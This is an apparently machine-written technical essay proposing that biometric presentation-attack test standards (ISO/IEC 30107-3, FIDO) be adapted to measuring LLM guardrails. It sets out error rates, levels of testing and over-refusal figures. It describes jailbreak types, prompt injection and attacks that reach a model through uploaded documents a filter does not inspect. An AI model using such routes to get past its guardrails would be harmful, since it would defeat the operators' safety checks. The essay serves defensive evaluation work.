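# Applying biometric spoofing test methods to the evaluation of LLM guardrails

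## Background: spoofing tests in biometrics and safety filters for language models

Spoofing tests in biometrics measure how often a system that recognises people by fingerprint, face or voice accepts a fake. An international standard for these tests has existed since 2017. A guardrail for a large language model (LLM) is a classifier or filter that inspects the model's input or output and blocks what its policy forbids, such as help with making a weapon. Guardrails are newer than biometric systems and have no settled equivalent of the standard. In both cases, attackers craft inputs that an automatic detector will mistake for legitimate ones. This similarity suggests applying the biometric test method to guardrails step by step and identifying where it does not fit.

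### How a fingerprint reader works and how a fake defeats it

During enrolment on a phone's fingerprint lock, for example, the owner touches the sensor a few times and the phone stores a reference, typically a list of the points where the skin's ridges end or fork. Each later touch produces a sample. Software extracts the same kind of points from the sample, scores how closely they match the reference, and unlocks the phone if the score exceeds a threshold.

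*FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passwordless login, defines two error rates. The false accept rate is the share of false identity claims that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. Testers usually estimate false accepts by comparing one person's finger with another person's reference, so nobody in the test is trying to cheat.

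An attacker can cast the phone owner's ridge pattern in a soft material and press the cast against the fingerprint sensor with their own finger. The comparison software then works as intended, and the phone unlocks. Making the comparison more accurate does not help much, since the pattern is the owner's.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a presentation attack as a presentation to the biometric sensor with the goal of interfering with the system's operation (ISO/IEC, 2023). *Presentation Attack Detection*, a set of slides by the head of an ISO/IEC working group on biometrics (Busch, 2024), includes a 1999 study that copied fingerprints left on smooth surfaces, a 2013 attack that used a fingerprint taken from a phone, and a custom silicone face mask from 2018 that cost more than $3,000. Most of these attackers are impostors, who want the system to mistake them for someone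 else. Others are concealers, who want to avoid being recognised, and some of them have altered their own fingertips to do so.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the automated part of a biometric system that distinguishes such attacks from honest use. In a fingerprint reader, it might measure how skin and blood absorb light. With PAD, the phone opens only if the PAD check classifies the touch as honest and the comparison finds a match. Brochures often call this "liveness detection", but the name is too narrow. Busch gives the example of make-up that imitates another person's face, where the wearer is alive and detection is hard because honest users wear make-up too.

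A bona fide presentation is an honest use of the system as its policy intends, including clumsy use by people with little training or skill. Clumsy use matters because presentation attack detection (PAD) measures properties of whatever is on the sensor and, as ISO/IEC note beside their definition of PAD, cannot infer intent. An awkward but honest touch may therefore look much like an attack.

### The ISO/IEC 30107 series

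The ISO/IEC standard for biometric presentation attack detection (PAD) has four parts. Part 1, first published in 2016, sets out the vocabulary and framework. Part 2 specifies data formats for passing on PAD results. Part 3 covers testing and reporting, and matters most for guardrails. *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4* adapts the method to mobile devices and offers some numerical values as best practice.

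ISO/IEC (2017) published the first edition of Part 3 in August of that year and withdrew it in January 2023, when a second edition replaced it. The second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) added a combined error measure and an annex on the roles in a test, and otherwise mostly clarified the text. Part 3 covers attacks at the capture device, but not tampering with stored references or with data moving through the system. It does not prescribe a particular PAD technology or assess a system's overall security.

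ISO/IEC 30107-3 tells a laboratory how to measure and what to report, but it sets no universal threshold between passing and failing (ID Tech Wire, *Neurotechnology Reports Level 2 PAD Evaluation for Face Liveness Technology*, 2026). Whoever certifies or buys the product has to choose one. The FIDO Alliance changed its PAD requirement to 7% in 2020, and a year later introduced two levels with limits of 15% and 7%. ISO/IEC (2020) included clauses on pass criteria and maximum error rates in a separate standard, 19989-3, which is used for formal security evaluations of IT products. A statement that a product "passed ISO 30107-3" is therefore incomplete unless it names the programme that set the limit.

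According to Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab*, the laboratory BixeLab ran 100 attacks and 50 honest transactions against a face-recognition product and recorded no errors of either kind. The attacks came from four species. The standard defines a species as all attacks made by one production method, whoever they imitate, so fake fingers made from the same recipe form one species even though each has a different ridge pattern. The label "Level 3" comes from outside the standard. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's glossary entry, traces the levels to the test programme of another laboratory, iBeta.

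### Three error rates in one worked example

ISO/IEC define many measures in Part 3, and the three most important are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) and the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). APCER and BPCER describe the PAD mechanism alone, while IAPAR describes the complete system.

APCER = attacks of one species that the detector passes as honest ÷ all attacks of that species

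BPCER = honest presentations that the detector flags as attacks ÷ all honest presentations

IAPAR = attacks of one species that the complete system accepts ÷ all attacks of that species

In a hypothetical test, a laboratory presents 200 fake fingers of one species to a reader, and volunteers make 500 genuine touches. The PAD mechanism passes 20 of the fakes, so the APCER is 20/200, or 10%. The comparison software matches only 12 of those 20, because some fakes carry a blurred pattern, so the IAPAR is 12/200, or 6%. The PAD mechanism also flags 15 of the genuine touches, so the BPCER is 15/500, or 3%. The comparison software then rejects another 5, which brings the false reject rate for the whole system to 20/500, or 4%.

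The measure that ISO/IEC added in 2023, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate, in this case 10%. ID R&D, a company that sells PAD software, works through a similar calculation and rightly notes that a vendor can reach perfect security by flagging nearly everybody, but that the sum reveals this because it includes the rate at which real customers are blocked.

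A presentation attack detection (PAD) mechanism usually produces a score, and somebody sets the threshold. This threshold, called the operating point, determines both error rates, since a stricter one stops more fakes but rejects more genuine users. Busch recommends reporting the share of genuine users rejected (BPCER) at a stated share of attacks accepted (APCER), for example 5%, and warns against single figures that combine the two errors. Biometrics researchers do not always follow this advice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) averages the two rates and pools all attacks into one group, while acknowledging that the standard treats each attack separately. The standard does so because a pooled average can hide a type of attack that nearly always succeeds.

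### Guardrails, refusals and jailbreaks

A chat service built on an LLM can stop a harmful request in at least two places. Developers train the model to refuse, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A guardrail is separate from the model, so an operator can add or replace one, or adjust its threshold, without changing the model. When a guardrail blocks something, the user sees a stock reply instead of the model's answer.

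*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, sorts them by where they act. Input filters check the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and output filters check the model's answer before it reaches the user. Checking the output catches harm that was not apparent in the prompt, but it adds delay because the filter has to wait for the answer. Between these two stages, other classifiers use the model's internal activations, the numerical states it passes through while processing text. They require access to the model's internals, so customers who use a closed model over the internet usually cannot build them. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier of this kind caught 68.2% of one class of attack, compared with 46.0% for an LLM instructed to act as the filter, with both wrongly flagging 3.5% of harmless prompts.

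A jailbreak is an input designed to get forbidden content out of a model despite its safeguards. Wang and colleagues distinguish prompts written by hand, prompts refined by an algorithm through trial and error, prompts generated by another language model, requests that are disguised or written in a language that safety training barely covers, and conversations that approach the goal over several turns. In a related attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Much of the published testing of guardrails concerns prompt injection, and the same error rates apply.

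Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and a judge, in their case another LLM, rates the model's answer as harmful. Similarly, a fake finger opens a fingerprint lock only if it gets past the PAD mechanism and then matches the reference.

### Matching the rates, and a first misfit

Wang and colleagues measure guardrails with three rates, each of which has an obvious counterpart in biometrics. The rates are in regular use, but matching them in this way is a proposal.

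| What the rate counts | Biometrics | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the detector lets through | APCER | Pass guardrail rate (PGR) |
| Honest uses that the detector blocks | BPCER | False positive rate (FPR) |
| Attacks that defeat the complete system | IAPAR | Attack success rate (ASR) |

The survey's own results show why the first and last rows should be kept apart. Wang and colleagues tested nine attack methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with and without various guardrails in front of it. One attack set consisted of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Prompt Guard, a small input filter also from Meta, let all of them through, a PGR of 100%. The ASR was 4.4% both with Prompt Guard and with no guardrail at all, so the filter contributed nothing on these prompts. An operator who saw only the ASR might credit the filter for a low rate that was due to the model,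 then rely on the filter to protect a more compliant model, where more attacks could succeed.

The pairing of PGR with APCER first fails for output filters. For Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which all run as output filters, the survey's PGR and ASR are identical for every attack because PGR is calculated over all attack attempts, including those the model had already refused, where the filter had nothing harmful to catch. On the 600 multi-turn prompts of an attack called ActorAttack, the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 22.7%, and Llama Guard's PGR was 22.3%. Allowing for some chance variation in the model's answers, the filter missed about 98% of the harmful text that reached it, although the PGR alone suggests that it stopped more than three quarters of the attacks. A true counterpart of APCER for an output filter would divide by only the harmful answers the filter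 had to inspect.

The second stage also serves a different purpose in the two systems. Fingerprint comparison checks identity and is not designed to stop fakes, so a fake that fails to match is a poor copy. A model's refusal training is itself a safeguard, and developers revise it from version to version. ASR can therefore change considerably while the guardrail stays the same.

The middle row doesn't show a difference in what a tester can know. A laboratory that made a fake finger knows it is fake. But a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question about a toxin, so a tester can only use the guardrail's policy to decide whether the question is a legitimate request.

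### Why the biometric method is worth borrowing

Guardrail studies tend to report results in ways that prevent comparison. For example, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports an accuracy of 75.4% for its classifier on 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts. According to the counts it also gives, the classifier missed 278 attacks, a PGR of 34.3%, and flagged 24 harmless prompts, an FPR of 5.7%. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these two error rates, and it also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test, so a filter that blocked every prompt in this one would score 66%.

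Other studies show how misleading a single rate can be. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares two off-the-shelf detectors. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it caught just 8% of indirect injections, which arrive inside a document or web page, and none of the plainly harmful requests. Neither is much use as a general filter, but each would look respectable if only its better rate were reported.

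The choice of threshold can change how detectors rank. *PromptShield* (2025) first compares them by the area under the curve, which averages over all thresholds, and PromptGuard is the best of the earlier products on that measure. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, which is closer to what a busy service could tolerate, InjecGuard does better than PromptGuard but still catches only 20.4% of attacks. If the filter is an LLM, the wording of its instructions can also change the results. The tests in *When Benchmarks Lie* varied only that wording, and the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while the FPR rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

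Papers also define a successful attack differently. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the judge gives the model's answer the top score of five for harmfulness. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that read web pages, an attack succeeds if any one of several attempts reaches its goal. A reader can infer almost nothing about the ASR under one rule from an ASR of 30% under the other.

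Biometrics addresses each of these problems with separate rates, results by species, a stated operating point and a fixed description of the item under test. Even so, ISO/IEC state in Part 3 that PAD error rates are not necessarily comparable across similar tests, and that another laboratory may fail to reproduce them, because they depend heavily on the attacks chosen and the tester's skill. BixeLab similarly advises buyers that a result holds for the attacks, test approach and product version in the report, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*. The method shows the conditions under which a number was obtained, but agreement between laboratories takes further work, including accreditation, the formal recognition that a laboratory is competent.

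Some organisations have started developing standard tests for guardrails and the systems around them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has drafted a jailbreak test that measures how far a system's rate of acceptable answers falls under attack. The test uses the same evaluators and five grade bands for every system. The testing firm NSS Labs published a white paper on independent guardrail testing in March 2026, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, according to IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). Both efforts partly overlap with biometric practice.

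Searches of preprints and the open web in early December 2026 found no publication that applies the whole biometric method to guardrails. For now, any such protocol has to be put together from work in the two fields. The biometric steps are established practice and the guardrail rates come from published research, but most of the links between them are proposals that no laboratory has yet tried.

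## Defining what is under test: the filter, the model or the whole service

A test starts with defining the item under test, which is the exact component, version and configuration that the result will apply to. "We tested the guardrail" could refer to a classifier running alone on a researcher's machine, the same classifier in front of a particular model, or a commercial chat service that also monitors its customers' accounts. The same attacks can produce very different results for each. Biometric laboratories face a similar choice, and the standard requires them to report it.

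### Three levels in the biometric standard

ISO/IEC 30107-3 divides evaluations by how much of the system they cover. The English text of *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), an entry in a Czech terminology database, requires a test report to name the level of evaluation and fully describe the item tested, including all settings and how much the evaluator knew about its presentation attack detection (PAD).

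The narrowest level is the PAD subsystem, where the evaluator can see an explicit decision about each presentation. For example, a fingerprint reader may log a PAD score whenever a fake touches it. Laboratories report APCER and BPCER at this level because calculating either rate requires knowing what the detector decided.

A data capture subsystem combines PAD with ordinary quality checks, and the evaluator cannot separate the two. If an iris camera captures nothing from a fake eye, the cause may be a liveness check or a poor image. The evaluator only knows whether the device obtained a usable sample, so the main measure is the attack presentation acquisition rate (APAR), the share of attacks of one species that yield a usable sample. For honest users, the laboratory reports how often the device fails to acquire a sample or to enrol them.

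A full system also compares the sample with the stored reference. For impostor attacks, the laboratory reports IAPAR and the false reject rate, along with the PAD or capture results if it can get them. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), a guide from a test laboratory, also calls full-system testing "matching testing".

IAPAR depends heavily on how strict the comparison threshold is. The standard gives the example of a system whose threshold is so high that no attacks succeed, but it also rejects 65% of genuine users. Lowering the threshold to a more usable level cuts the false reject rate to 1% but raises IAPAR to 41%. The fakes and the PAD mechanism could be identical in both cases, so an IAPAR of zero is not evidence of good attack detection.

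### Attacks that get no response

Sometimes a device does not react at all. ISO/IEC define the attack presentation non-response rate as the share of attacks of one species that cause no response, for instance because the fake finger is too unrealistic for the reader to register. The bona fide presentation non-response rate is the same measure for honest users. The evaluator has to define a non-response, for example as no image appearing within five seconds. A non-response is a failure when the user is honest, but it can be a good outcome for an attack, since a response might help the attacker work out how the detector operates.

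The FIDO Alliance counts a failure to acquire during an attack as a trial but not as an error. Suppose a laboratory runs the required 150 attack transactions for one species, and the reader accepts 9 fakes and captures nothing in 50 other transactions. The IAPAR is 9/150, or 6%, which is within the stricter limit of 7%. If the laboratory left out those 50 transactions, the rate would be 9/100, or 9%, and the product would fail to meet that limit.

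This rule favours unresponsive devices, but FIDO compensates for that by counting a genuine user's transaction as a false reject if every attempt in it ends in a failure to acquire.

Guardrails can also fail to respond, as when a filter times out, returns an error or receives more text than it can process. Some services then block the prompt, while others "fail open" and send it to the model unchecked. A sensible adaptation of FIDO's rule would keep every attack that the filter failed to process in the denominator, and count it as a filter error if the prompt reached the model. A legitimate request that gets no answer would count against the service.

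If a fingerprint reader does not react to a material, FIDO lets the tester stop after at least three fakes and record an IAPAR of 0% for that material. Guardrail tests should not adopt this shortcut. It saves the work of making fake fingers, but prompts take little effort to send, and a temporary outage would look the same as a perfect defence.

### The same levels for a guardrail

The levels can be adapted to guardrails as the filter alone, the filter plus the model, and the whole service. This mapping is a proposal. It fits best at the first level, where a tester who can see the filter's decisions can report its pass guardrail rate (PGR) and false positive rate (FPR) much as a laboratory reports APCER and BPCER.

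From outside, the filter and the model together resemble a data capture subsystem, because a tester who receives a polite refusal often cannot tell which one produced it. The closest counterpart of APAR would be the share of attacks that draw any real answer, harmful or not. Testers can go further and measure the attack success rate (ASR).

The whole service includes everything else the operator has put around the model, such as file uploads, web search, rate limits and account monitoring. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and can lead to a suspension. Testing the whole service also produces an attack success rate (ASR), so any published ASR needs to be labelled with the level tested.

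Biometrics has a partial precedent for account monitoring. The clause on offline detection in Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh covers systems that reach a PAD result hours or days after the presentation, or that run a newer detector over stored samples. A report on such a system must explain where the offline check fits into the overall process. For a chat service, the delay determines which attacks the monitoring prevents. If the operator suspends an account on Tuesday because of a harmful answer on Monday, the suspension stops only later attacks, and Monday's attack still succeeded.

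Results can differ widely depending on which level is tested. Suppose Service A has a weak filter, a cautious model and active monitoring. Testers first switch the monitoring off and send 1,000 attack prompts from 50 accounts. The filter passes 800, but the model refuses most of these and gives only 40 harmful answers. When the testers repeat the run with monitoring on, account suspensions prevent 30 of the 40 harmful answers, leaving 10.

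Service B has a strict filter, a compliant model and no monitoring. The filter passes 50 of 1,000 typed attacks, and the model gives harmful answers to 40 of those. The service also accepts uploaded documents, which the filter does not inspect. The testers try the whole service with 500 typed attacks and 500 attacks hidden in documents. The typed attacks produce 20 harmful answers and the hidden ones produce 400, for a total of 420.

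| Level tested | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone (PGR) | 80% | 5% |
| Filter plus model (ASR) | 4% | 4% |
| Whole service (ASR) | 1% | 42% |

A buyer who compared only the filters would choose B, and one who compared filter plus model would see no difference.

Service B's result is only possible because some attacks bypassed the filter. If PGR and ASR are measured on the same attacks and the filter inspects all of them, ASR cannot be higher than PGR, because every successful attack must first pass the filter. A low PGR with a high ASR therefore suggests an uninspected route or a different set of attacks. Biometric systems are similarly vulnerable to injection attacks, which bypass the sensor and feed data directly to the software.

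### Input and output filters in the SoK benchmark

The 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues measured the first two levels with the same attacks. It covered nine guardrails in 13 configurations, protecting two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13b-v1.5. The attack prompts included 1,000 jailbreaks collected from public sources, the 600 multi-turn prompts and the 315 Bengali prompts. Six other attack methods each started from the same 100 harmful instructions. To test legitimate use, the researchers used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

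Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner both as input filters and as output filters. The output versions read the prompt as well as the model's answer. The table gives each configuration's averages over the nine attack methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 23.7% without a guardrail. The last column is their rescaled FPR on OR-Bench, where 1 marks the configuration with the fewest false positives and 0 the one with the most.

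| Guardrail | What it reads | PGR | ASR | False positive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 70.4% | 22.7% | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.95 |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 35.2% | 14.3% | 0.46 |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% | 0.56 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.91 |

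PGR improves greatly when the filter is moved to the output, mostly because the counting method described earlier treats attacks that the model had already refused as blocked by the filter. ASR barely changes, and for WildGuard and GuardReasoner it is slightly worse. These figures are unweighted averages, so 100 conversations from the most successful attack count as much as the 1,000 collected jailbreaks.

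The reduction in false positives is more convincing. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts when given only the input and fewer than 5% when also given the answer. The worst configuration, a version of an input filter called SelfDefend, blocked 22.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to context. For instance, a question about killing a computer process contains an alarming word, but the answer makes the harmless meaning obvious.

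A second reason is probably that the model itself can refuse a harmless question. The output filter then receives only a harmless refusal and correctly lets it through. Its FPR can therefore be low even when the service turns away many legitimate users, and only a test of the filter and model together would show this.

The benchmark also includes SmoothLLM, a guardrail that cannot be tested by itself because it makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, has the model answer them and compares the results. The average ASR was 23.7% with no guardrail and 30.3% with SmoothLLM. On the multi-turn ActorAttack prompts, it rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM mainly works against attacks that append a string of odd characters. That could explain why it gave little protection against other attacks, but not why they succeeded more often than with no guardrail.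 Whatever the cause, a guardrail that rewrites the model's input has to be tested with the model it will protect.

### How FIDO freezes the item

After choosing which level to test, the tester has to keep the item from changing. ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Results can also be sensitive to the test conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) compares PAD software on several smartphones in office light, in low light and with automatic image capture. Its statistical model predicts that a typical system that wrongly flags 1.4% of genuine users in office light would flag 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Against the 3% benchmark, the same software could pass in office light and fail in low light.

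The FIDO Alliance deals with this partly through an allowed integration document, in which the vendor describes the intended environment and the ways a manufacturer may build the component into a product. For example, a fingerprint sensor might be approved for a range of glass thicknesses, and the laboratory then tests items that represent the range. The laboratory also checks that nothing the document permits, such as a protective cover over a camera, would interfere with the component. Under the Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification Process and Requirements*, the document's rules then govern how the certified component may be integrated into an authenticator, the device or software that logs the user in.

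The vendor chooses a threshold, which must correspond to its claimed false accept rate. That threshold stays fixed across the tests for false accepts, false rejects and presentation attacks, so the vendor cannot use a strict threshold against fakes and a lenient one for genuine users. Some systems update the stored reference each time the owner unlocks the device. The laboratory first lets these systems learn from genuine users, then switches off updating.

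For software that runs with ordinary phones and cameras, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to deliver the product in a software container, a package that includes what the program needs to run. The laboratory may host the container on its own machines or with a cloud company, but the laboratory must have exclusive access during the test. The test environment must be separate from the vendor's commercial and development systems, and the cloud company may not access the software or data inside. The vendor may not receive the test images or keep them for later use.

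FIDO is less secretive about the attacks themselves. Laboratories give vendors the recipes and materials for the chosen fakes well before testing. Sharing recipes is riskier for guardrails, because a vendor could use the recipe for a text attack to generate thousands of examples and train the filter on them before the test.

The laboratory also logs every interaction with the item, including failed attempts, threshold settings and sensor cleaning. Each entry records the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. If part of the test uses stored samples, the laboratory first runs the samples from live use through the offline software in the same order, and the offline decisions must match the live ones exactly.

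### What the record would hold for a guardrail

A guardrail test could use a similar record, although no standard yet prescribes one. At a minimum it would include:

- the exact versions of the filter and the model, with file checksums if the tester has the files
- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction to the model, and any instructions given to an LLM that acts as the filter, whose wording alone greatly changed detection rates in *When Benchmarks Lie*
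- the full policy text in force during the test, since it determines which requests are legitimate
- the filter's threshold and what the service does when the filter fails to respond
- the languages and types of input covered, such as typed text, images and documents
- the tools available to the model, such as web search, and whether the filter inspects what they return
- the amount of conversation history the filter sees, and the settings that control randomness in the model's answers
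- whether account monitoring and rate limits were on, since FIDO recommends switching rate limits off for its tests

The record should also describe how several filters work together. FIDO asks vendors who combine face and fingerprint recognition whether the product always collects both or requests the second only when the first is inconclusive. A guardrail might similarly send a prompt to a larger classifier only when a small one gives an uncertain result. The tester would then measure the combined decision and record both thresholds.

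### Why hosted models are hard to freeze

If the filter and the model are both available as files, a laboratory can run them on its own machines and meet nearly all of FIDO's conditions. The provider of a hosted model can change the model's weights, a hidden system prompt or a built-in filter without changing the product name, and the tester may have no way to notice. Using a dated model version reduces this problem, but the version may not cover the filters around the model.

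The laboratory also cannot withhold the test data from a provider whose servers process every prompt. It can ask for a contract that bars the provider from storing the prompts or training on them, but it would have to trust the provider to comply. A dedicated copy of the service under the laboratory's control would be closer to FIDO's container. But the provider would have to trust the laboratory with valuable model weights, and the copy might lack the public service's account monitoring.

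If a laboratory sends hundreds of attacks from one account, the service's monitoring may suspend the account halfway through, after which every attack fails for reasons unrelated to the filter. Testers who want to measure only the filter and model need an exemption from monitoring. In a whole-service test, monitoring has to stay on, and the record should show how the attacks were spread across accounts and when any suspension took effect.

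FIDO's replay check could help detect some unannounced changes. The tester could send a fixed group of control prompts at the start, middle and end of the test. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester would have to compare rates rather than require identical sequences. If a filter blocked 180 of 200 control prompts on the first day and 150 on the last, the tester should not pool the results from those days as though they came from one item. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing changed, since the provider may have changed how the service handles other prompts.

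## Measuring how often legitimate requests are blocked

Biometric laboratories recruit ordinary people to test how often a device rejects honest users. A tester measuring a guardrail's false positive rate (FPR) has to collect requests instead, and then decide which are legitimate.

### How biometric laboratories recruit honest users

The FIDO Alliance requires a test crew that resembles the product's market. Each of three age groups (18 to 30, 31 to 50, and 51 or over) must make up 25% to 40% of the crew, and men and women must each make up 40% to 60%. Similar quotas apply to three bands of skin tone. FIDO cautions that a vendor's own employees may differ from real users in education and background.

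Each subject makes 10 genuine transactions. Staff may ask a subject to press harder or move to different lighting, but any other guidance has to come from the product itself. The transactions must vary, for example in finger pressure, moisture and angle, or in pose and expression for a face system. If staff suspect that a subject is deliberately misusing the device, they may remove the data only if they have outside evidence. Without that rule, a laboratory could dismiss a rejection by blaming the subject.

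The ISO/IEC definition of honest use includes clumsy use, but FIDO's test crew is probably more skilled than many real users. Crew members can practise first, and the rules call for motivated people who know the product. The results may therefore understate how often a device rejects hurried first-time users.

FIDO also offers an optional check for differences between groups. It requires 245 subjects, who report their own age, gender and skin tone. The product runs at the same operating point as in the main test, and its false reject rate must be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups.

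FIDO chose 6% after running simulations. With only about 50 people in a group, a few unlucky rejections can make a fair product look biased, and this limit keeps the chance of such a mistake below 5%. But it can also let real differences pass. A product that rejects 1% of younger users and 5.5% of older ones could meet the limit for both. The check also examines each characteristic separately, so it could miss a problem that affects only older women with dark skin.

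### Sampled traffic or written requests

A guardrail tester can sample real user requests or write harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. A random sample of real requests gives an estimate of how often the filter blocks ordinary users. The written requests show which kinds of harmless request the filter wrongly blocks, but not how often people send them.

User traffic is closer to FIDO's crew, because people write for their own purposes and without guidance. They make spelling mistakes, paste in half a document or switch languages mid-sentence. The test set should keep these requests. Some filters are designed in ways that make them prone to blocking such text. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, tested an LLM-based filter modelled on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and its instructions prohibited "garbled language".

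FIDO's rules also prevent a few very frequent users from dominating the data. A chat service has the same problem if one business customer sends thousands of near-identical requests. Sampling users first, and then requests from each user, would reduce this problem. Another option is to remove duplicates. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) did this with about 25,000 conversations from a Taiwanese chatbot, which left 21,012 different prompts. However, the measured block rate then no longer estimates the share of all requests that the filter blocks.

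Usually only the operator has the service's traffic, and nobody has labelled which requests are legitimate. An outside laboratory can use a public collection of real conversations such as WildChat, though the people in those conversations may differ from the service's users.

XSTest, the standard set of written requests, contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words in harmless contexts, and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) correctly divides by the 250 safe prompts alone when it reports over-refusal, the rate at which a system refuses harmless requests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for its filter, which corresponds to 12 of the 250 safe prompts. Dividing the same 12 by all 450 prompts would give 2.7%.

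*PGuard* (2026) reports both kinds of test for the same family of filters. Depending on the version, the filters blocked an average of 6% to 15% of prompts from XSTest and the similar but larger OR-Bench. They blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless queries in real text traffic. A good test would include both kinds of request but report them separately, because an average of the two would depend mainly on how many borderline prompts the tester wrote.

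### Refusal figures from production traffic

Anthropic has published several figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Outside attackers spent thousands of hours trying to break this prototype, and it resisted them well, but its refusal rate would have made the service close to unusable.

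An improved CBRN version refused about 1.74% of traffic. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports on a successor classifier in shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without blocking anything. The classifier flagged 0.05% of queries from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

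| System | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| 2025 improved CBRN version | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 1.74% |
| 2025 chemical-weapons version | Increase in refusals over 5,000 conversations | 0.38 points |
| Earlier design in the 2026 comparison | Production queries refused | 0.073% |
| 2026 production version | Production queries flagged | 0.050% |

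The new system's 0.05% and the earlier 0.38%, which Cunningham and colleagues compare, count different things and come from systems with different rules. In their own more informative comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries and the new system refused about a third fewer. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but were less robust or cost more to run.

As long as nearly all traffic is legitimate, each of these flag rates is a rough upper limit on the FPR. A filter that flags 0.05% of all queries cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.05% of the legitimate ones. The flag rates are not true FPRs, because some flagged requests were presumably real attacks.

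Some users can face a high rate of false positives even when the average is low. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. When Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the one that used the model's internal activations flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others. If 1% of a service's queries were about chemistry and all its false positives were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean blocking 5% of chemistry queries.

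### The result depends on the harmless prompts

ISO/IEC do not expect biometric error rates for honest users to vary significantly if a laboratory recruits a completely different group from the same population. Guardrail results are much less stable. Zizzo and colleagues ran 15 defences on two collections of prompts, one with 9,543 harmless prompts and 1,844 attacks, and the other with 10,327 harmless prompts and 376 attacks.

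Their summary tables give recall, the share of attacks caught, and precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks. The FPR can be worked out from these. For IBM's Granite Guardian, a recall of 91.6% on the first collection means that it caught about 1,689 attacks. Those made up 90.5% of its alarms, so about 177 alarms were false, and 177/9,543 is 1.9%. The same calculation for other defences gives:

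| Defence | FPR, first collection | FPR, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 15% | 19% |
| NeMo-style filter | 36% | 63% |

All five did worse on the second collection. Zizzo and colleagues had trained the DeBERTa classifier on data from the same sources as the first collection, which may explain why it did worse on the second, but they did not train the other four.

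Studies can even disagree about which error a filter makes more often. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guardrail models, finds that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma filters block safe content much more often than they miss unsafe content. In the first collection above, however, Llama Guard 2 missed 27% of attacks and blocked under 1% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma's FPR was also below 1% in *TWGuard*.

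The choice of harmless prompts also matters when the tester sets the threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used harmless prompts that sounded alarming to set the threshold for a simple classifier of a model's activations. The classifier then flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4% of them.

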